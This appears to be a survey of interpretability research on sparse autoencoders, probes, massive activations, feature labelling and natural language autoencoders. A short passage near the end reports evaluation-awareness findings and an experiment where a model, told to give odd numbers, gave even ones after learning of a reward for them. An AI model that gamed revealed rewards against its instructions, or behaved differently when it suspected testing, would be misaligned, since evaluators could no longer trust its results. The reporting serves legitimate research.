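These results show that SAE latents are worse detectors of the concepts people chose, but not that the latents are unreal. Suppose a model has 50 separate features for kinds of harmful intent, such as weapons and fraud, but no single feature for harmful intent in general. Each of the 50 is active on a different 2% of harmful prompts and on no harmless ones. If an SAE found all 50 perfectly, each latent would have an AUROC of only 0.51, while a probe that added them up would have an AUROC of 1.

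Smith and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, along with SAEs learning the relevant features badly or missing some of them. They consider the result evidence against SAEs as a practical tool whichever explanation is right. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that the test is weak evidence about whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even with a perfect dictionary, he wrote, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than a full one. On this view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. His argument is harder to apply to the drop on reconstructions, since that probe could use the whole reconstruction.

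Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the labelled one. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test of a claim about the model, because the labels would come from what the model does.

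Even when a probe succeeds, the model may never use the information that the probe reads, or may use it along another direction. Finding out requires an intervention, and the probes' low steering scores in AxBench are a reason not to assume that steering along the probe's direction will work.

### Better selection and better dictionaries

Later work has narrowed the gap in steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used users' tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums as labels. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored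 0.615 in AxBench. They still did not steer as well as prompting.

Leaving out the check for an effect on the output hardly changed this result. Latents chosen only for where they are active therefore tended to have the effects that their labels implied, which is good evidence that those latents do more than detect their concepts. But keeping the 50 best pairs shows only that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, whereas AxBench fixed the concepts first and tested how well SAEs could handle them.

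Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, changed the SAE instead. Ordinary SAE latents can't be negative, so a contrast such as male and female needs two of them, while a single difference of means covers both sides. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so its latents can be negative. When they steered two models towards safer answers, at two layers each, AbsTopK's safety scores were within about a point of those for difference of means. Ordinary SAEs were only one to three points behind.

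SAEs also detected features less accurately than linear probes in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations whose true features are known. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) Noise in real language data therefore can't fully explain the gap.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe can be perfect in training and still fail on new combinations of concepts. In their experiments SAEs also failed, mainly because the learned dictionaries contained the wrong directions. Searching for the best coefficients for each vector didn't help with those dictionaries, but it worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary. They also tried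 this search on real activations, using a dictionary learned by an older method. This combination was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the raw activations of Pythia-70M, and it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. These results suggest that sparse dictionaries can beat probes in some cases, but they don't show the same for SAEs.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but argue that they all come from tasks such as detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept in advance and many other methods can work. They argue that an SAE is most useful for discovering concepts the researcher has not named. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on a headline. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of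 headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model directly.

Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once researchers have used a latent to form a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. Even a latent that misses half the protest headlines may lead them to the right hypothesis. Success at discovery is therefore weak evidence that the latent is one of the model's own features.

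The shortcuts in the datasets are discoveries of this kind, and ordinary probes could find them too. But Kantamneni and Engels say in their post about the work that SAEs made finding them considerably easier in practice, because tools for browsing latents already existed. They also expect a single probe to miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most relevant pattern in the data.

Marks described a case between known and unknown concepts, in which researchers know the concept but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier trained to predict professions from biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues removed this reliance by switching off latents they judged to be about gender, without using labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it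 had seemed.

Direct tests of discovery have given mixed results. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to propose differences between the answers of several language models. When they compared many models at once, the SAE's proposals were confirmed more often than those of methods based only on a language model. In their other comparisons, the two approaches did about equally well.

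*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with an improved language-model method, which describes how two models' answers to the same prompt differ, groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. On 500 new prompts, this method's proposals and the SAE method's were about equally accurate and interesting, but the SAE method's were more literal. For example, when a new version of Gemini began to use more tables, the language-model method described the change as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

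Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to the test prompts. The SAE in this study ran on a separate model that read those answers, so it had no access to the activations of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

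## Whether the largest activations carry meaning

A quick way to look for a concept's latent is to run one example through the model and pick the latent with the largest coefficient, but this can pick the wrong one. Cunningham and colleagues looked for their apostrophe feature this way, at the last apostrophe of a sentence that ended with the name Dave. The most active latent mainly responded to an outlier dimension, which is a coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large values. The second responded to apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien". The latent they went on to study ranked third. Raw coordinates were no better. Of the two highest and two lowest at that token, three were outlier dimensions.

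Across many layers and model sizes, the feature that matched best between Riggs's dictionaries was the one for the beginning and end of the first sentence. It appeared to be linked to outlier dimensions, though he said he still had to confirm this. If the link holds, the feature that scored highest on his test for real features may have little to do with a text's meaning.

### Massive activations

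In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the most extreme values in the residual stream. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median size was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values at one layer, of which at most four were massive.

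Massive activations always occur at the same few coordinates (two in LLaMA2-7B) and at a few kinds of token. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. Mistral-7B and Phi-2 also have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The LLaMA2-7B pattern looks very much like Riggs's first-sentence feature, so a massive activation is probably the source of that feature, though he studied a different model.

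Outlier dimensions in the older sense have fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the usual definition, which requires values above 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in a quarter of the layers. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held the massive activations. Some later papers treat outlier dimensions and massive activations as one phenomenon.

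### How they arise

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early MLP blocks write them almost at once. In LLaMA2-7B this happens in the second of 32 layers. The middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations stay nearly constant. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign.

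The MLP blocks in these models multiply two linear readings of the same normalised vector h. For the affected coordinates, the output is roughly

output ≈ λ(s · h)²

Here s is a unit vector, the trigger direction, and λ is a large constant. In LLaMA2-7B, normalisation gives h a length of 64. If h has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with s, its projection on s is 57.6, and the square of that is about 3,300. An unrelated vector typically has a projection of about 1, so the square is also about 1. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they become massive together.

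The first token ends up near the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns almost any vector towards s. In all seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Nearly the same thing happens to full stops and line breaks, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

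### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks as well. Each head in an attention block spreads a total weight of one over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them holds useful information. In that case, many heads put most of the weight on the first token, whatever that token is.

Normalisation links the two phenomena. Suppose the first token has values of 2,600 and 1,500 at two coordinates and about 0.2 at the other 4,094. Scaling this vector to a length of 64 turns the values into 55, 32 and 0.004, whereas the same 0.2 would become 1 in a vector without massive activations. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector whether the text began with "The" or "Dear", and a head can learn to use that vector as a default.

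Nearly all current language models are pre-norm, meaning each block normalises its own copy of the stream while the stream itself can grow without limit. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs to find out whether massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. The sink ratio in the table measures how common the sinks are.

| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
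|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each block's output normalised too | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gates in the attention blocks | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Limiting the size of the blocks' outputs removed most of the massive activation but left the attention sinks. Training only on predictions with a long context removed most of the sinks without removing the massive activation. So the two coincide because of the pre-norm design, and each has its own function. Massive activations supply constants to all the later layers, much as extra parameters would. Sinks work within individual heads, letting each one ignore distant text when only nearby words matter.

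### What breaks without them

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no such effect. But replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts hardly changed perplexity or accuracy. The model therefore depends on these values but not on how they vary between texts, so they can't carry much information about what a text says.

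The result therefore depends on the choice of ablation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the comparison for the direction with the most variance, the first principal component, at a middle layer of eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving every token the same average coefficient along this direction raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, while giving each token the average for its position in the text left the loss at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position average raised the loss, from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because many of its extreme tokens have no fixed position.

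A trained model's dependence on massive activations doesn't show that every model must have them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested whether they arise only because a single stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. It gave small models a scratch stream that blocks could overwrite and an answer stream that blocks could only add to. The models made their predictions from the answer stream, and a massive activation still formed there, at a fixed coordinate and mainly on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the answer stream concentrated it further.

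Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function. But a standard model with extra normalisation inside its attention blocks had much smaller outliers and about the same perplexity. Models seem to develop massive activations readily and then depend on them, although other designs can work without them.

### Growth during training

Which coordinates become massive depends largely on the random seed used in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard version, and neither of the other versions shared any of them. In the standard version, these three were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55%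 at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training, as most of the other large coordinates shrank.

Weight decay, a routine training technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, limits the growth. In a model with 51 million parameters, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient cut the peak by about half. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made the predictions slightly worse. The size of a massive activation depends partly on a training setting, which is another reason not to read it as a measure of importance.

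### Dense latents

Massive activations affect few tokens, but sparse autoencoders also learn latents that are active on almost every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are hard to label from excerpts, and some researchers have suspected that SAE training creates them. The frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 removes them.

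Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this suspicion at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, layer 25. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. So the dense latents come from something in that subspace, and training doesn't produce them regardless of the data. The test doesn't show that each dense latent is a separate feature of the model, because other directions could reconstruct the same subspace equally well.

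Dense latents tend to come in opposed pairs, one for each direction along a line, because ordinary SAE latents can't be negative. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, so exactly opposed latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent. The same trend held in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

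Using the Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, they identified six types:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Those for paragraphs ignored line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting only.
- Context latents, in the middle layers, follow the current topic of a passage.
- Entropy latents affect how certain the model's prediction is. They lie in directions that the final matrix almost ignores.
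- Alphabet latents, in the final layers, raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a given letter. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.
- Meaningful-word latents, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Principal-component latents are an opposed pair that reconstructs most of the first principal component.

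The meaning of a context latent seems to change with the text, whereas a latent is usually thought to have one meaning. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along each direction and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same text, the judge found at most 5% of cases unclear for the pairs that steered best, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the direction represents whichever topic is current, although the researchers couldn't rule out a general property too abstract to name.

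The entropy latents seem to work through normalisation. Suppose the final activation vector has a length of 10 and gives one token a score 3 points above another, which makes it 20 times as likely. Adding 10 along a perpendicular direction that the final matrix maps to zero raises the length to 14.1. Normalisation then shrinks the original component by a factor of 1.41, so the gap falls to 2.1 and the first token is only 8 times as likely. In the experiment, removing one opposed pair made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected if the latents work through normalisation.

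Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense latents, and they think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. The labels also come mostly from one model and one dictionary per layer. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim well for some dense latents, but not for dense latents in general.

### Distorted scores

A few large coordinates can dominate any measure that squares or multiplies activations. Suppose two vectors have 511 unrelated coordinates of magnitude about 1 and a last coordinate of 50 in both. Their cosine similarity is about 2,500 / (2,500 + 511), or 0.83. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes this problem and recommends standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, if the last coordinate has a mean of 50, subtracting it brings the cosine down to about zero.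 Other remedies are to remove the top principal components or compare the coordinates' ranks instead of their values.

Variance has the same weakness. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component of Pythia-160M's activations accounts for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. The share falls back to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it stays at about 4% to 5%, so training produces the dominant direction.

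An SAE can then score well by reconstructing one direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained fraction overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained fraction elsewhere

For the paper's Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, the first component's share of the total variance, w, is about 99.89%. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

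The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents by ablation effect. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the vector (100, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. It can use one latent along (1, 0), or two along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a coefficient of 83.3, whose second coordinates cancel. Removing the second of the pair leaves (50, 66.7), so the second coordinate, which was correct, is now off by 66.7. This error comes from breaking the cancellation, but it makes the removed latent look important. In four models, removing only the parts of the top 50 latents outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of their average effect on the loss.

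TopK doesn't favor the single latent over the pair, because both solutions fit within its limit on active latents. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because the pair's coefficients add up to 167 instead of 100. This may help explain why Riggs's dictionaries, which used an L1 penalty, learned such similar versions of the first-sentence feature.

### Normalising vectors and excluding tokens

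Leaving out the first token fixes the problem only in some models. It cuts the first component's share of variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share falls only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays above 99%, because other tokens also have extreme vectors.

A limit on vector length excludes those tokens wherever they occur. For the Qwen-Scope dictionary that did worse than guessing the average vector, excluding vectors more than five times the median length removed 0.8% of tokens and lowered the unexplained fraction from 1.02 to 0.24. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) excludes tokens whose vectors have a squared length more than 20 times the median. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, these tokens accounted for essentially all the reconstruction error. In the other four models, excluding them changed the score by less than 0.03.

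An SAE never learns to reconstruct tokens that are excluded from its training. When a GPT-2 SAE trained this way replaced the activations at every token, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as Liu and Han did before running ICA, and restoring their original lengths afterwards kept the loss at 4.13. Removing the first component before training and adding it back exactly after reconstruction reduced the error in the rest of the vector by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models tested.

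Anything a researcher removes from the residual stream for analysis, even the average vector, has to be put back before the model continues running. The average is nearly the same for different samples of prose, but Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that it keeps most MLP neurons in Phi-2 switched off by default. Removing its direction from the stream at layer 10 made strong neuron activations about nine times as common. It also changed the model's predictions more than 20 times as much as removing an equal amount along a random direction.

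For an existing dictionary, the simplest correction is to remove from the ranking any latents that overlap with the first component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by patching five of the 50 top-ranked latents to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The correction raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, where the first component is less dominant, the rate was about 64% with or without the correction. The largest directions are real, and the model's computation depends on them, but they often aren't about the text. In models where they dominate, a search for features that are about the text has to look further down the ranking.

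## Testing what activates a feature and what it does

A candidate latent still needs a label, and the label can be wrong about which texts activate the latent or how the latent affects the output. Simulation scoring, which Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023, tests only what activates a latent and uses just ten fragments of text. Newer tests use more text, generate new text, or intervene in the model.

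### Detection scoring

In detection scoring, a language model reads an explanation of a latent and judges which texts activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps.

1. Record where the latent is active in 10 million tokens of web text.
2. Show a language model 40 fragments of 32 tokens that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask for an explanation.
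3. Give a judge, which is also a language model, the explanation and 200 other fragments. Half of them activate the latent, with equal numbers from each tenth of its range of activation. The judge answers yes or no for each fragment.

Detection cost about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation because the judge gives a yes-or-no answer instead of predicting a coefficient for every token, so detection can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. In a related test called fuzzing, the judge sees fragments with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. An explanation that names the right word but not its context can pass fuzzing but do worse on detection.

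The judge can reject an activating text, which is a false negative, or accept a non-activating text, which is a false positive. In this invented example, a latent responds to words for going back, such as "return", "retreat" and "regression".

| Explanation | Activating texts accepted | Activating texts rejected (false negatives) | Other texts accepted (false positives) | Other texts rejected | Accuracy |
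|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'return'" | 40 | 60 | 2 | 98 | 69% |
| "Verbs of movement" | 95 | 5 | 57 | 43 | 69% |

The two explanations have the same accuracy, but one is too narrow and the other too broad, so researchers need both error counts to know how to improve a label.

Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts also makes labels look better than they are. Suppose the latent is active in one text in 1,000, so that 100 of 100,000 ordinary texts activate it. A judge with the narrow label would accept 40 of those 100 and about 2,000 of the rest, so 98% of the accepted texts would be mistakes. The choice of non-activating texts matters too, because random ones are rarely close to the latent's topic and are easy to reject. Paulo and colleagues say that this choice needs further work.

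### Why top examples mislead

Explanations written only from the strongest activations tend to resemble the narrow label in the table. Paulo and colleagues found that such explanations were good for excluding non-activating texts but missed many weak activations. Explanations written from examples across the whole activation range scored better on average, although some were too vague. Testing only on the top examples would not have shown this difference.

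Top examples can also depend on the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took one vector per sentence from BERT's last layer and, for each coordinate, looked at the ten sentences with the highest values. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear label for the coordinate, but the three labels would have been different.

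Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences from a new corpus are a different group of neighbours. The researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets.

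This problem affects sparse autoencoder latents less, because a latent can stay inactive throughout a corpus that lacks its feature, whereas every corpus has ten sentences that lie furthest along a direction. The choice of corpus still affects how many latents activate. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never activated in one web sample, compared with only 1% in text closer to the dictionary's training data.

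### Latents that stop activating when a text is reworded

A latent can be unreliable even when its label is right. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether TopK latents stay active when a text is paraphrased. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it.

They trained dictionaries of three sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2, each with 32, 64 or 128 active latents. Common latents were nearly always stable. For rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors), raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497. Quadrupling the dictionary size changed average sensitivity by less than 0.01. Reconstruction improved as more latents were active, so measuring it did not reveal the drop in sensitivity.

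Rewording a text can make a latent inactive because of how TopK selects latents. When k is large, many latents have nearly equal scores around the cutoff, and a small change in the activation vector can reorder them. In one case with k = 128, a rare latent ranked 128th on the original text and 155th on a paraphrase, so it was no longer active. Among the latents closest to the cutoff, 94% became inactive after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

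The sensitivity figures call for caution, because a latent that represents a particular wording should become inactive when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity on the average of all the vectors in a text, although the dictionaries had learned to reconstruct single-token vectors, so the figures may not hold for single tokens.

They also tried a loss term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. A researcher who relies on a rare TopK latent to detect something should therefore try several wordings before concluding that the feature is absent.

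### Text written to activate a direction

Corpus searches can only find text that the corpus contains. The text-writing model that De Schamphelaere and colleagues introduced in November 2026, called a MAEM (Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel), avoids this limit. It starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives the direction v in place of an ordinary token. The score for a text is

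score = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ)

Here hₜ is the original model's activation vector at token t, so the score depends on the token that best matches v. The MAEM first learns from directions paired with corpus texts, then from reinforcement learning with this score as the reward, so nobody has to label the directions.

The researchers tested it on 512 latents from a dictionary that they had not used in training. For each latent, v was the encoder direction, so a higher cosine generally means a higher activation. The 89% success rate counts a latent as activated if at least one of eight texts activates it. For 30% of the latents, the best of the eight texts produced a higher activation than anything in 10 million tokens of corpus text. With 64 texts per latent, 6.5% still never activated. Many of the failures were rare latents or latents for position and layout. Eight texts failed to activate 29% of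 the latents for lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those for topics.

A latent that the MAEM fails to activate can still be meaningful, because a language model that had seen corpus examples could write texts that activated such latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that some directions don't contain enough information about the context in which the latent is active.

A success proves that the text is enough to activate the direction, but not that such text is what usually activates it. A judge accepted only 38% of new activating texts when given explanations based on the MAEM's texts, compared with 71% when given explanations based on corpus text. The MAEM-based explanations also produced fewer false positives, so they were too narrow, like "the word 'return'" in the table. This is probably because the reward favours the single best match, which makes the texts for a latent too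 similar to each other.

The method did much better on directions that aren't dictionary latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions for 334 concepts from AxBench and asked a judge to pick the right concept from ten. The judge was right 96% of the time with eight texts from the MAEM and 61% of the time with eight corpus texts.

### Natural language autoencoders

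A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation vector in words instead of writing text that activates it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of a language model. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector R(z). They train both copies to reduce the loss

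L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Before this training, the two copies learn from summaries of the text before the token, which gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. The later training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, but the summaries and a penalty for departing from their style keep it readable.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The reconstructor is only a weak check on single statements. Deleting a true statement usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the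 difference was noisy.

You can check a MAEM's text by running the model on it, but this doesn't work for a description such as "the model suspects a test", because it only shows how the model processes that sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the vector. The description may still be wrong about what the vector represents.

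Šekrst and Geld apply this argument to evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model tracks the difference, but a state that represents artificial-looking prompts would show the same pattern.

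Researchers can test a description by editing it and using the edit to steer the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the outputs. This produced odd numbers more often than steering along a random vector did. The result shows that the model's internal state affects its choice, though Šekrst and Geld point out that this state might represent the instructions rather than a belief.

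NLAs can still recover information that a MAEM misses. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both on factual questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For 82% of the questions, at least one of eight NLA descriptions named the step, compared with 50% for the MAEM's texts, although the NLA's outputs were four times as long. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) reduced the number of false claims with extensions such as letting the NLA use several layers and positions. They also found that long training made results on some auditing tests worse, so the longest-trained version isn't always the best to use.

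A third approach trains a model to predict existing labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on published labels for its own SAE latents. A judge rated its explanations of new latents 76 out of 100 for similarity to the published labels, compared with 59 for copying the label of the most similar training latent. Because the published labels may be wrong, the paper also used simulation scoring, where the new explanations did about as well as the published labels.

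### Replacing the activation vector

Tests of how features affect a model's output can start with the whole dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Pythia-70M's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

Many papers convert the result into a percentage called the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

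Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstructions replace the vectors, and L₀ is its loss when the vectors are set to zero. If these are 3.00, 3.35 and 10.00, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss, even though perplexity rises from about 20 to 28.5.

The percentage also depends on the baseline. If replacing every vector with the average vector gives a loss of 5.00, using that baseline instead of zero reduces the score to 82.5%. Zeroing is especially harsh because it removes massive activations, so a dictionary can raise its score a lot by restoring values that hardly vary between texts. The increase in loss, here 0.35, doesn't depend on the baseline.

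Replacement loss measures how much useful information a dictionary misses in total. It is weak evidence about single latents, since a dictionary could omit a rare feature entirely without visibly changing the average.

### Removing a feature

When researchers remove a single latent, they need to separate its effect from the error of the whole reconstruction. Suppose the reconstruction raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.35, and removing one latent raises it to 3.36. Removing the latent added only 0.01, but comparing with the original model would give 0.36. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing the reconstruction with and without the latent. Riggs instead subtracted the latent's contribution from the original vector, which keeps the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

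Hoang and colleagues studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of arbitrary words, and the model had to give the label for a new example. They selected latents that were active on at least 90% of examples and removed them all at once. Removing nine latents from a TopK dictionary reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. As a control, they removed 20 other sets of nine latents with similar frequency and strength, and accuracy averaged 94%. The difference was smaller in a copying task with a ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was 96% after removing the selected latents and 98% after removing the controls.

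They then checked whether each latent had the same effect in different texts. Removing a latent always changes the activation vector along its decoder direction, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the token scores. Among 239 latents selected for tasks such as copying (some counted more than once), only three changed the scores in a consistent direction. For example, a latent that helps copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. A logit lens reading of its decoder direction can't show this difference, because it gives the same list of tokens for every text.

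Latents for facts can also have inconsistent effects. Hoang and colleagues selected latents for information about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 they could test in enough contexts, only 25 had an effect in one consistent direction. About 2,000 had effects largely confined to a few directions, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. These figures come from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per latent. They show that a label for a latent's effect may hold only in some contexts, but they don't show that the latents are unreal.

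### Editing one attribute

Some interventions have a large effect because they change many things at once. RAVEL, the benchmark on which the mixture of factor analysers did well, tests for this. In one example, the model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of". The researcher runs the same prompt for Tokyo and patches selected latents from that run into the Paris run, as described earlier. The edit succeeds if the model answers "Japan" but still gives the usual answers to questions about the language and continent of Paris.

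Copying the whole activation vector could also produce "Japan", but the model would probably then answer every question about Paris as if it were about Tokyo. RAVEL therefore has to measure the facts that should stay the same as well as the one that should change. This makes it a stricter test than checking that adding or removing a direction has some effect.

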